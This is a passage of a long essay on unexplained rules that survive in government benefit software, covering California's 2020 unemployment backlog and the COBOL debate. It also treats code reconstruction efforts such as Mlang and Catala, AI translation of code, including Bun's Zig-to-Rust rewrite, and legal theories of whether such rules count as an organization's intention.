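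More staff would have helped some families return their forms, but the program would still have asked for forms it didn't need. Underfunding therefore doesn't explain the error well, though it may help explain why nobody found it sooner. There is also no good evidence that anyone had forgotten a reason. The federal rule was in force the whole time, and the programs didn't follow it.

### California's review queue

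Old rules were only part of the reason California's unemployment system failed in 2020. When the pandemic closed businesses, millions of people applied to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), and many waited months for money. In July the governor appointed a "strike team" to find out why, and its leaders published their findings from six weeks of interviews and observation in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020).

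Most people applied online. The system approved a claim automatically if it passed a series of checks, and otherwise sent it to staff. In one week in August, EDD received an average of 60,368 online claims a day, and the checks diverted 40% of them, or 24,147. Staff had never got through more than 2,400 such claims in a day, so at that volume they could have kept up only if the checks had diverted about 4%. The design had worked well enough the previous winter, when the system sent staff 2,312 claims a day, which they could just about manage, but it failed when conditions changed, much as with Ariane 5.

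Identity checks caused 78% of the diversions. For example, the system flagged a claim if the applicant gave a middle initial and the federal Social Security record had none, or vice versa. Everyone at EDD knew the checks were meant to stop people from claiming in someone else's name. But of 183,167 identity cases from May to July, staff judged only 804 (0.44%) to involve impostors. Richardson and Pahlka print the percentage as .04%, apparently by mistake.

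The checks could favour criminals. According to The Connector's *Born Under Punchcards*, a review of Pahlka's book *Recoding America*, fraudsters with stolen records could match the official data exactly, while honest people often didn't know how Social Security had recorded their names.

The figure of 804 isn't a full count of fraud, because tens of thousands of people never answered EDD's requests for documents. EDD treated the lack of an answer as a sign of fraud, but the strike team thought many of these people might never have received the letters. The database had no room for long addresses, so staff had to shorten them by hand, and nearly 7,700 were still waiting to be shortened at the end of August. Letters to those addresses would have come back as undeliverable, so an honest claimant could look like a fraudster because their address was too long.

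When the strike team proposed switching off the least useful flags until a better identity check was ready, EDD held back because it thought it would be wrong to relax fraud controls during a surge that might be partly fraudulent. Richardson and Pahlka estimate that acting promptly would have kept hundreds of thousands of claims out of the queue. They acknowledge that organized fraud was a serious threat, so EDD's worry was reasonable even if these flags did little to stop it.

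EDD's incentives favored the same result. Federal standards required it to keep improper payments below 10% and to make 87% of first payments within 21 days. It met the first standard but had never met the second. It had a team for overpayments but none for underpayments.

### Layers of technology and policy

The main database ran on an IBM mainframe and probably dated from the 1980s, though the strike team didn't try to trace its origins. Thousands of COBOL scripts processed transactions there overnight. In the 1990s and 2000s, staff wrote "macros", small programs that imitated a clerk's keystrokes on the mainframe screen. Web-based systems followed from about 2013. EDD had contracted separately for two of these, which looked almost identical but kept separate data and work queues. Each layer relied on the older ones, which made the older ones harder and more expensive to change.

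In WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2023), Pahlka described the layers of technology as an expression of layers of policy built up since the Social Security Act of 1935. One claims processor, who had been at his agency for 17 years, kept apologizing to Pahlka's colleague for being "the new guy".

The training manual ran to 800 pages and still left out much of what the job required. Experienced staff had passed on workarounds by word of mouth, and different teams knew different ones. This unwritten knowledge is close to what Naur meant by a theory, except that clerks held it as well as programmers. Hiring thousands of people made things worse because new staff could not learn the job from the manual. They needed about six months before they could process claims, and experienced staff had to stop processing claims to train them.

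EDD didn't know how large its backlog was. Its director told legislators that about 239,000 cases were waiting. Pahlka's team expected to check that number in a couple of days, but needed seven weeks and arrived at 1.2 or 1.3 million. The system's records were little help because they showed only the first check a claim had failed, and one work queue with an alarming name held 730,023 items that staff could safely ignore. The scale of the problem had become obvious mainly because desperate claimants were phoning their legislators.

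By late September, more than 1.6 million claims were outstanding, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID-19* (2020). About 600,000 were unprocessed applications and the rest were interrupted payments. The office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that EDD delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers over the whole pandemic. None of these totals shows how many people were held up by an outdated rule.

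EDD also had many problems that could have occurred with brand-new software. In its reply to the strike team, EDD (2020) said it had begun the year with enough staff for an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Field offices had hundreds of pounds of unopened mail. EDD hired call-centre agents who could reset passwords but couldn't fix a claim, so in one week they resolved at most 1.4% of the calls they answered. It also stopped payments on 1.1 million claims that it suspected of fraud, without telling people first, and more than 600,000 of those turned out to be legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022). LAist reported that California workers who appealed against a denial won more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter of the time in the rest of the country.

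EDD stopped taking new claims for two weeks, until 5 October, to install an automatic identity check (YubaNet, 2020). The strike team expected the check to raise the share of claims handled without staff from about 60% to 91%.

Some obstacles turned out to be trivial. California prints the birth date and number on a driving licence in red ink, which the office scanner couldn't read, so clerks copied both onto each document by hand until someone adjusted the scanner.

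Bigger repairs had been waiting for a replacement system. EDD had spent three years gathering requirements for one without choosing a contractor or writing any code. Meanwhile, staff put off improving confusing forms because the new system was supposed to fix them. Richardson and Pahlka recommended restarting the project in smaller steps. They also warned about "policy myths", which keep a rule in place because everyone thinks the law requires it, when the law is often much more flexible.

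### Was COBOL to blame?

Mar Hicks's essay *Built to Last* argues that COBOL did not cause the failures in unemployment systems across the United States that many people blamed on it in 2020.

The evidence from California mostly supports Hicks. About 60 full-time staff maintained the mainframe, and claims processors tended to use its plain text screens whenever they could. Some of the worst delays occurred when a newer web system had to copy its changes back to the mainframe. Staff regarded waits of 10 to 20 minutes as normal. Neither the web team nor the mainframe team could see the whole problem, and nobody was in charge of the connection between the two systems. Pahlka similarly told WBUR that COBOL also runs behind airline reservations, and that old layers aren't necessarily a problem if they connect well.

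The evidence that COBOL is to blame is even weaker outside California. Australia's compliance system dates only from 2018, yet it was applying an unlawful rule by 2022. The Medicaid programs wrongly treated a family as one unit, which they could have done in any programming language.

Old technology was part of the problem. So much depended on California's mainframe that changing it was slow and risky, so people built around it. But a designer chose the limit on address length, and COBOL didn't require it. Replacing the language while copying the old limits would still have left staff shortening addresses by hand.

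### Forgotten choices and other causes

The cases look rather different once each has to answer the same two questions, whether people knew about the rule and whether more money would have solved the problem. The answers below are judgements from the evidence above:

| Rule | What was wrong with it | Did staff know about it? | Would more money or staff have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: cancel without a further decision | The law had changed | Some did, but the lawyers apparently didn't | No |
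| Australia: income apportionment | The agency had misread the law | Yes, it was normal practice | No |
| Medicaid: renew families as a unit | The law required a check on each person | Unclear | No, though more families might have returned their forms |
| California: match names exactly | It delayed many honest people and caught few impostors | Yes, and they defended it | Partly, because trained staff could have cleared the queue |
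| California: limit the length of addresses | Real addresses didn't fit | Yes, they worked around it every day | Partly, for the same reason |

None of these cases is clearly an unexplained rule like the invented 26-day limit. California's address limit comes closest, since nobody appears to have recorded why the field was that size. In the other cases, people could usually give a reason for the rule, but the reason no longer held, had never been correct, or had nothing to do with how well the rule worked. Keeping a reason without ever checking it may be more dangerous in practice than losing it.

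That conclusion needs some caution because of how these cases came to light. Outside lawyers, a tribunal, a federal agency and angry claimants each had some standard by which the rule looked wrong. When a rule's purpose has vanished completely, they have much less to compare it with. If the rule delays a few people for a few weeks, it may never lead to an investigation, so official reports probably undercount such rules.

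Finding the reason for a rule doesn't settle what to do about it. In 2013 one of California's online applications for food assistance had about 212 questions, including whether the applicant owned a burial plot. Pahlka told WBUR that she had used this question for years as an example of pointless bureaucracy. Then she mentioned it to a federal official who had written the regulation behind it. He explained that Congress had told his agency to assess people's assets, and a burial plot is an asset. He later agreed that perhaps he shouldn't have written the regulation that way, because it helped produce a form so long that people gave up.

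### Systems under change in 2026

Governments are still making slow progress on their oldest systems, as GAO's count of finished projects showed. The cases here suggest that a system's age only partly predicts whether it will cause trouble. A search for 40-year-old programs would have found California's mainframe but missed the Australian system, whose rule the law had most plainly overtaken.

American states also have to reprogram their Medicaid eligibility systems for work requirements, which are due to start for some adults in January 2027. Someone will have to decide what each system does when a person's records are missing, like Ruth's doctor's certificate in the food-benefit example. A system that treats a missing work record as proof that the person hasn't worked will cut off some people who have. The household error of 2023 also suggests testing the systems on families whose members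 should get different answers. Tests that use only families in which everyone qualifies, or no one does, will not reveal that kind of error.

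## Can the reasons be recovered, or the rules safely rewritten?

When an agency replaces an old program, it has to decide which rules to carry over. For an unexplained rule, it must either find the reason, which the code alone can't supply, or decide without knowing it.

### Three histories for the 26-day limit

Suppose the staff of the invented agency have never heard about the tapes and have three theories of their own:

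| Theory | Where the number came from | What to do if the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed statute | A 1986 law required a check after 26 days, and the legislature later repealed it | Drop the test once lawyers confirm the repeal |
| Overnight processing | Claims with longer gaps needed extra searches, which the 1988 mainframe couldn't finish by morning | Drop the test once engineers confirm that today's machine can cope |
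| Fraud campaign | In 1989 investigators caught a gang that invented jobs with gaps of about four weeks between them | Keep the test, or find a better one, until someone checks whether the fraud still happens |

A programmer would have written the same five lines under any of the three theories. Evidence changes the odds between theories only if it is more likely under one than under another, so if the staff gave the theories 50%, 30% and 20% before reading the lines, they should keep those figures afterward.

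Evidence from elsewhere can help. Suppose an old logbook shows that a programmer added the test in March 1989. The staff think this date had a 60% chance if the fraud theory is right, and a 10% chance under each of the others. Multiplying each theory's starting probability by the chance of that date gives 0.05 for the statute, 0.03 for overnight processing and 0.12 for fraud, which add up to 0.20. Dividing each result by that total raises the fraud theory to 60% and lowers the statute to 25% and overnight processing to 15%. The theory that was least likely is now the most likely, but by their own figures the staff would still have a 40% chance of being wrong if they accepted it. The calculation also can't show whether all three theories are wrong, as they would be if the number really came from the tapes.

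### Ways of searching for a reason

The logbook is a simple form of version history. A version-control system stores each change to a program with its date, its author and a short message. A programmer can step back through the changes to the line containing 26 to find the one that introduced the number. The message for that change might refer to a memo from the fraud unit, or just read "fix". If the agency didn't load its COBOL into such a system until 2004, every older line will show the date of the loading and the name of whoever did it.

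An analyst can also extract the program's business rules by starting from a result, such as the value of CLAIM-ROUTE, and working backwards to find every input and test that affects it. The analyst then writes each test as an ordinary sentence and looks for a law or a page of the manual that requires it. If nothing matches, the test is probably an unexplained rule, so this method is good at finding such rules but not at explaining them.

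Characterization tests record what a program does now and treat that as the standard. A tester enters claims with gaps of 25, 26, 27 and 28 days, sees that the first two go to payment and the others to review, and saves these results as the expected answers. If someone later changes the program and a 27-day claim goes to payment, the test fails. This catches accidental changes in the cases the tester tried, but it also protects bad rules, as it would have protected Colorado's unlawful income limit on cancer patients.

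Interviews with former staff can recover a reason that nobody wrote down. In The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail*, a group of current and former US federal technologists write that "people are essentially the documentation in legacy systems". They add that sometimes the only person who can confirm how something should work is an employee who has been there for more than 50 years. But people forget, and they may sincerely give a reason they worked out afterwards. California's "policy myths" probably survived partly in this way. An interviewer should therefore ask for dates and names that someone can check.

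Finally, the agency can run the old and new systems side by side on the same claims and compare the results. Each difference points to a mistake in the new program, or to a rule or mistake in the old one that nobody had noticed. Someone still has to work out which program is right. The federal technologists expect a national system to need hundreds of thousands of such tests. They also warn that calculations may give different results after a conversion from COBOL, even to Java, a common replacement.

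### Reconstructing France's income tax program

Researchers used several of these methods on the program that calculates French income tax. The public finances directorate (DGFiP) had written it in M, a language it designed for its own use in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how the researchers built Mlang to replace M's ageing compiler.

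By then the tax rules filled about 90,000 lines of M. In the 1990s the directorate had also needed to run the same calculation several times with different figures. It lacked the expertise to extend M, so it wrote the extra logic in another language, C. That code grew to 35,000 lines, which the directorate kept private because it feared security problems.

The researchers began without access to the compiler. They made up test cases, typed them into the directorate's public tax simulator, and adjusted their description of M until it predicted the simulator's answers. This persuaded the directorate to take them seriously and let them read the compiler's source code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away. Working out how M behaved took more than a year.

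Reading the compiler explained some of M's oddities. When a program in M adds an empty box on a tax form to a number, the box counts as zero, but when it multiplies a number by an empty box, the result is empty. This happens because the old compiler does each calculation twice, once with the amounts and once with markers, where 1 means filled and 0 means empty. For one filled box and one empty box, adding the markers gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the result counts as filled, while multiplying them gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the result counts as empty. This explains how the compiler produces these results, but not whether anyone at the directorate wanted empty boxes to work this way.

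The rounding rule is harder to explain. The usual way to round a positive amount to a whole number is to add 0.5 and drop the fraction. The French program adds 0.50005, so it rounds 10.49996 up to 11, while the usual method gives 10. The extra 0.00005 may compensate for tiny errors in the computer's arithmetic, but that is a guess. Mlang can reproduce the rule exactly without anyone knowing the reason for it.

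Merigoux and colleagues also learned which details mattered by changing them. Every test still passed when they calculated with far more digits, but the results were wrong when they changed the computer's standard rounding mode. An agency could experiment on an unexplained rule in the same way and learn what depends on it, though not why somebody chose it.

Mlang matched the old system on every case in the directorate's private test suite, and the directorate approved it as a replacement. The match is strong evidence that the two systems behave alike, but weaker evidence that they follow the tax law, because a test suite covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Three years later, *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) noted that few projects had tried to replicate a program that a public administration was already using, and that most attempts to turn legislation into programs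 had created something new.

### Writing the reason down in advance

It is much cheaper to record a reason when somebody makes the decision. Many software teams do this with architecture decision records, short notes that they keep in the same repository as the code. In 1988 the invented agency could have written this one:

```
Decision 14: hold claims with gaps of more than 26 days
Context: Records sends a tape every 26 days. A longer gap
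   usually means that a tape has not arrived.
Decision: send the claim to review and telephone Records.
Consequences: a few claimants will wait several days.
Reconsider if: the tapes stop or the departments merge.
```

If the team changes its mind, it adds a new record to replace this one and keeps the old one for reference. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey calls missing or outdated records like these "intent debt". With this note, the agency could have dropped the rule when the departments merged in 1996, if somebody had thought to look for the note. But programmers record only the decisions they notice, and the programmer in Ruth's case might not have noticed making one.

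Another approach is to keep the law and the code in one document. Merigoux also worked on Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the matching code beneath each passage. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, proposes that a lawyer and a programmer write this code together. In Ruth's case, they would have had to translate the sentence about people who are unfit for work, so the question of whether February counts would have been more likely to come up while a lawyer was there to answer it. And when Australia's parliament changed "must" to "may", whoever updated the text would have had the code for the automatic cancellation right below it.

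The Catala team interviewed lawyers and programmers in a French administration and concluded that the strict division of labour between them was artificial. The programs there also depended on test cases written by lawyers, and tight budgets limited the number and quality of these tests. When the team translated the French rules on family benefits into code, it found a bug in the official program, according to the abstract of *Catala*. A rewrite designed only to match the official program would have reproduced that bug.

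Catala still leaves some reasons unrecorded. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) point out in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* that it forces the programmer to commit to one interpretation. This helps expose gaps and inconsistencies in the law, but unless someone adds a note, later readers won't know that there was another interpretation or why the team rejected it. A statute may not give its reasons either. The clause on food benefits, for example, doesn't explain why its limit is three months.

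### Turning benefits policy into code with language models

Translating a section of tax law by hand takes hours, so researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In March 2025 two groups at Georgetown University published four experiments on the rules for food stamps (now called SNAP) and Medicaid in seven US states. They reported them in the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*:

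| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about who is eligible | Mostly relevant, but answers about all the criteria at once averaged only 2.0 out of 5 for completeness |
| Summarize official policy documents | Generally accurate, but often incomplete or padded with irrelevant details |
| Fill in a template of rules for each state | Without the documents, 100% correct on citizenship and work requirements but 0% on income and asset limits; more accurate with them |
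| Write code that decides eligibility | Unusable from a simple prompt, partly correct from a detailed one |

In the last experiment, the researchers also tried working in steps, from a summary to an outline of the logic to code. The resulting program didn't run, and they warned that each step needs checking for errors before the next. The two people who scored the first two experiments weren't experts in the states' policies. The models, mainly GPT-4o, are also well out of date. Even in 2024, a newer model, o1-preview, did much better than GPT-4o at turning a simplified insurance policy into code, according to Stanford Law School's *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI* (2024).

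Some reasons may remain impossible to recover however good the models become. GPT-4o got citizenship rules right from its training data because they are much the same everywhere, but it needed the documents for income limits, which differ between states and change often. The reason for the 26-day limit would be harder still to recover, because it concerns one agency and nobody published it. A better model could search the archives faster, but it can't find a reason that left no trace. It might instead write a convincing paragraph about monthly pay cycles, which staff could mistake for the real history.

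Lorenzo and colleagues asked models to translate French legal provisions into Catala and compared the results with human translations. In one sample about housing benefit, the correct code applied a figure until the end of September 2023, but the model's code applied the same figure until the end of December. Nothing about the December date looks wrong, so a reviewer would have to check it against the law. The researchers had few tests that could run the code, so they mostly measured how closely it resembled the human version. They consider their results comparable to those for other programming languages.

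### The plan for Social Security's COBOL

These experiments all started from a written policy, but moving an old system to a new language starts from the code. In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL within months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Wired. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL. That code issues Social Security numbers and calculates payments, and even minor changes could cause failures across several programs, according to *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, Reader Supported News' reprint of the Wired article.

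The agency began an earlier migration in 2017, expecting it to take five years, but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*. This time DOGE apparently intended to use AI to translate the code.

The federal technologists wrote their article to oppose this plan. They accepted that AI could translate lines of COBOL directly, but argued that the output would be little use until people understood what the system did. In their experience, most of the time goes into testing the new system rather than moving the code, and COBOL systems lack the tools to automate that testing. This is their judgement as practitioners, not the result of a controlled test of AI on COBOL, and the models have improved since.

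The plan's outcome is unclear. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, with information up to February 2026, describes the agency as modernizing its IT "over several years". That rules out a complete replacement within months, but it doesn't show how much COBOL the agency has translated. The agency also plans to carry out some of its auditors' recommendations only in the new systems, much as California put off improving its forms.

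Meanwhile, the agency has fewer people to interview. More than 7,500 workers left under pressure in the administration's first year, and by January 2026 the agency had its smallest staff since 1967, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. The Center, a think tank, opposes the cuts, and its figures cover all staff, not just those who understood the software.

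### Half a million lines in eleven days

A private project has since shown how quickly software can be translated from one programming language to another. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days that May. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model he used, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

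Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had it write a guide from the discussion. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others, which couldn't see the first one's reasoning, looked for faults. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. The agents then fixed the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks. Because these tests were written in a third language, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

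The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That estimate might be low, because The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years when the original keeps gaining features. The new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. In July the programmer Simon Willison found signs that Anthropic's Claude Code was already running the new version on users' machines, which he thought might number in the millions (Willison, 2026).

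At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, translating 60 million lines would cost about $18.5 million, a small sum for an agency that pays out more than a trillion dollars. But Bun had advantages that an old benefits system lacks. It was only five years old, it had thorough automated tests, and its original author, who still held what Naur calls the theory of the program, was there to answer questions. A realistic budget for Social Security would have to include writing the missing tests and finding people who know what results the system should produce.

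### What a faithful translation carries over

Old rules can last even when rewriting software takes little work. Sumner wanted the new Bun to behave like the old one, and any rule that passes such a test can survive the rewrite, whether or not anyone knows the reason for it.

This happened with a small detail of how Bun reads text. One common text format uses two bytes for each unit. If a file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one. The Rust version crashed, so the team made it ignore the last byte too. This was sensible given Hyrum's law, since other people's programs might have relied on the old behavior. But the fix didn't require anyone to ask whether ignoring the byte had ever been deliberate.

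The agents also copied at least one mistake. Bun's code for storing long filenames miscounted by one at the edge of a list. The translation to Rust added a new mistake, a temporary number left in the code, which cut the total capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The old mistake was discovered only because real projects then reached the faulty edge and Bun crashed.

The translation also removed faults. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes, including memory leaks, crashes and help text in the wrong colour. People can recognize these as faults without knowing anything about the program's history. The 26-day limit doesn't look like a fault. An agent translating the invented agency's program into Rust would write something like this:

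```
let route = if gap_days > 26 { Route::Review } else { Route::Pay };
```

The translated line passes every characterization test, and a claimant with a 27-day gap still waits. The reason may now be harder to find. If the agency starts a new version history with the translation, the line will appear to date from 2026, and a later programmer may mistake it for a recent decision.

An agency that rewrites a program must choose a standard for judging the new version. If it uses the old program's behaviour, as the Mlang and Bun projects did, payments will continue as before, but so will unlawful and pointless rules. If it works from the current law, as the Catala team did, those rules will stand out, but it may lose useful ones that nobody wrote down, such as a check against a real fraud. Lower translation costs make it more affordable to do both. The agency could write one version from the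 old code and another from the law, run them on the same claims, which would reveal the 26-day rule within a day, and have staff investigate every difference.

Cheaper programming could also make it worthwhile to test removing the rule. In the earlier calculation, removal saved $20,000 over ten years but a trial cost $30,000. Suppose AI agents could set up the trial for $3,000, and the trial would reliably reveal any problem before it did harm. If there were a 2% chance of a problem, the agency would gain an average of 0.98 × $20,000 − $3,000, or $16,600, without learning why the limit was 26.

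The trial's reliability, though, depends on the unknown reason for the rule. If the agency switched the rule off for one claim in a hundred, the extra work would hardly slow the computer, so the trial wouldn't expose a limit on overnight processing. Fraudsters wouldn't yet know the check was gone. If a law still required the check, the results wouldn't show it. The staff could allow for these possibilities by extending the trial in stages, timing the overnight run, auditing a sample of paid claims, and asking a lawyer to search current law. Those precautions would cost more than $3,000 and cover only the reasons someone had thought of.

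## Is an old rule in the code still the organization's intention?

Suppose the invented agency has moved its program to Rust and kept the 26-day limit because nobody could rule out a good reason for it. A claimant with a 27-day gap waits five weeks for her money, and her lawyer asks whether the agency meant her to wait. Nobody who works there chose the limit or can explain it. But the agency runs the program every day and pays a whole unit to review the claims the program picks out.

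Whether the limit is still the agency's intention can affect what the agency owes her. The Australian law professor Elise Bant notes in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that liability, defences and remedies often depend on whether someone caused harm deliberately, knowingly or by mistake. On one view, the limit is the agency's intention because it is part of the agency's procedures. On another, it counts only if the agency would endorse it after examining it properly. The limit might also have a function that nobody intends, or belong to nobody.

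### Intentions in procedures

Lawyers have traditionally looked for a corporation's state of mind in a person who acts for it. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that this is because a corporation can think and act only through people. For the 26-day limit, the relevant person might be the programmer from 1988, who has left, or the current director, who has never heard of the limit.

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have its own intentions because it has a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organization chart, which shows who may decide what, and rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the corporation's. When people in the right positions follow those rules, the corporation acts for its own reasons, which can differ from theirs. For example, a company may merge to enlarge its market even if some directors voted for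 the merger to please a friend or annoy a rival.

On French's account, the status of the 26-day limit depends on how it got into the program. If the programmer copied it from a regulation, the limit had been through the agency's procedures, but if the programmer guessed, it never came before anyone entitled to make policy. A manager presumably accepted the finished program, but it is unclear whether that means accepting every number in it. Critics also object that companies often don't make decisions the way their official structures prescribe.

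Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, avoids that objection by looking at what an organization does. According to her theory, systems intentionality, a corporation has no natural mind and so has to act through systems of conduct, such as policies, habits and programs. These systems reveal its state of mind and also constitute it. Her usual example is a cook following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook intends to bake a cake, even if the mixing is done by a food processor or by a helper who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making cakes but serves customers pancakes week after week, the cook evidently means to make pancakes.

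Bant distinguishes a general intention to do something from a specific intention to bring about a particular result. An organization that runs a system always has the general intention, unless it can show a mistake. So the agency does intend to send 27-day claims to review, but its specific intention is much less clear. An outsider who sees the test, the queue and the delay might reasonably conclude that the agency distrusts people with interrupted careers, but if the limit was there to catch missing tapes, nobody ever meant it to target them.

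Bant could answer that the agency's present practice shows its present intention, whatever people thought in 1988. That would mean the agency's intention changed when the departments merged in 1996, although nobody edited the rule or thought about it. This is odd, but perhaps no odder than the Ariane software becoming dangerous because the rocket around it had changed.

Her theory does describe the agency's ignorance rather well. She holds that an organization knows the critical features its system needs to work. The program needs the number 26 but runs just as well without a reason for it.

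### The Captain Cook College case

The High Court of Australia used reasoning of this kind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It removed safeguards from its enrolment process despite a known risk that people would enrol unwittingly or on unsuitable courses, and that some would still be enrolled on the date when the college could claim their fees. The college claimed more than $50 million under the loan scheme, according to the consumer regulator, the ACCC, in *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding*.

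Citing Bant's work, Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman reached a similar result separately, treating the system as though it were a natural person. A court that reasons this way can find that a company acted knowingly without identifying an employee who had the knowledge. Bant argues that two more of the seven judges endorsed Gordon's analysis.

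The case is weaker support for calling the 26-day limit an intention. Bant, who devised the theory, accepts that the court endorsed it only partly and only for the issues before it, which arose under a consumer-protection statute. The college had also changed its process recently, despite a known risk, so its intention was much easier to find than any intention behind a limit set in 1988.

The two judges also gave different accounts of what makes a system the company's own. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people in control. Gordon allowed that a system can develop "organically as a practice". Bant prefers the broader version, because otherwise senior staff could protect the company by never checking how it operates. The difference could matter a great deal if a programmer guessed the number 26. Senior people had authorized the program but probably not the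 number, though nearly four decades of daily use would make the number a practice.

### Mistakes and "legacy systems"

Bant accepts that organizations make real mistakes. An employee may press the wrong button, or a programmer may copy a figure wrongly. If somebody at the agency typed 26 instead of 36, the agency began by doing something it didn't intend. But Bant would make the organization prove the mistake, and she finds the excuse less believable the longer the system runs without correction. An agency that has lost its records would struggle to provide that proof. Requiring it is harsh on the present staff, but it would give organizations a reason to record why they chose a rule.

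Bant developed this argument partly in response to a scandal in Australian finance. Firms had charged customers for services they never provided, usually through automatic deductions, and some kept charging customers who had died. Executives told a public inquiry that they hadn't known. They described the charges as accidents or system errors, and banks partly blamed "legacy systems". Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance knows its customers will die. If its program keeps taking money until a person intervenes, and the firm gives nobody that job, she would treat the missing check as a choice.

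In a 2022 case she cites, the Federal Court accepted that a coding error had led a firm to charge such fees. But the firm had neither noticed nor fixed the error, which added to its blame.

A cook can see pancakes, and a firm can match its charges against a list of deaths, but the agency sees only claims in a review queue, which is also what it would see if the queue were working properly. Years of repetition are poor evidence of intention if nobody could have recognized the result as wrong.

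Bant builds on the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who argues that people extend their minds with recipes, maps and notes, and that a corporation's algorithms can similarly be part of its mind. Morrison and Mota define the corporate mind as a set of long-lived beliefs about how the world is and intentions about how it will be. By that definition, the 26-day rule may preserve an old belief more than an intention, because the agency behaves as though it still believed that a long gap means a missing tape. People hold outdated beliefs too, but someone who phoned about missing tapes would probably stop once there were no more tapes.

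### Rules an organization would correct

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make that capacity for correction central in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, a group agent needs some way to keep its beliefs and goals reasonably consistent, but its views don't have to match its members' views.

Suppose three directors have to decide whether to keep the 26-day limit. They agree that it is worth keeping only if long gaps suggest fraud and a review can detect that fraud:

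| | Do long gaps suggest fraud? | Can a review detect it? | Keep the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the limit, they drop it by two to one. But they keep it if they vote on the reasons and accept the conclusion the results support, even though two of the three oppose it. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes are more than a count of its members' attitudes. So the agency could intend something that hardly anyone in it supports, but it would need some procedure for weighing the matter to form that intention.

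This suggests that an old rule is still the organization's intention if the organization, knowing the relevant facts, would keep it through its normal procedures. This test gives sensible results in some real cases. California's unemployment office defended its name-matching checks when the strike team challenged them, so the checks count as its intention. The Australian department let the automatic cancellations run for about ten months after lawyers had raised the problem, so the cancellations in that period are hard to call an oversight.

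An unexplained rule is harder to judge because nobody knows the relevant facts. The agency would keep the limit if it was a sound check against fraud and drop it if it had to do with tapes. If the directors met tomorrow, they would probably weigh removing the limit and leave it in place out of caution. They would intend to leave the rule alone, but not exactly to make people with 27-day gaps wait. Treating their caution as approval would attribute to the agency a policy it has never considered.

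### Functions without intentions

A rule might have a function even if nobody intends it. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan explains a thing's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and produce offspring with hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function.

If the agency kept the 26-day rule through several rewrites because it caught missing tapes, then the rule's function is to catch them, even though it has been unable to since 1996. But code often survives because nobody touches it, and in that case the rule was never selected for its effects. The move to Rust wouldn't count as selection either, since the tests would have preserved the line whatever it did. If the review unit had successfully defended the rule because it brought in work, the rule's function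 would be to keep the unit staffed, which nobody would call the agency's intention.

Daniel Dennett thought that people interpreting an artifact need not defer to its maker, who may have been wrong about what it was good for. They can instead ask what purpose its design would suit. Suppose an analyst finds that the 26-day test catches a common kind of fraud. On Dennett's approach, the agency could reasonably treat it as a fraud check from then on, whatever the programmer intended. If no purpose makes sense of the test, the agency has a modest reason to try removing it.

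Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, held more bluntly that the purpose of a system is what it does. This principle is useful when officials defend a bad system by describing their good intentions. But the 26-day rule delays claimants, gives reviewers work and adds a moment to each night's processing, and we can't tell from Beer's principle which of these effects is its purpose. Downes (2026), in *POSIWID*, objects more generally to looking for purposes in systems, because people design some systems but nature doesn't design any.

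These accounts of function may help the agency decide what to do with the rule, but none of them shows that it intends anything. The claimant's lawyer would still need to show that someone chose the delay, or at least ought to have noticed it.

### Weizenbaum's systems without authors

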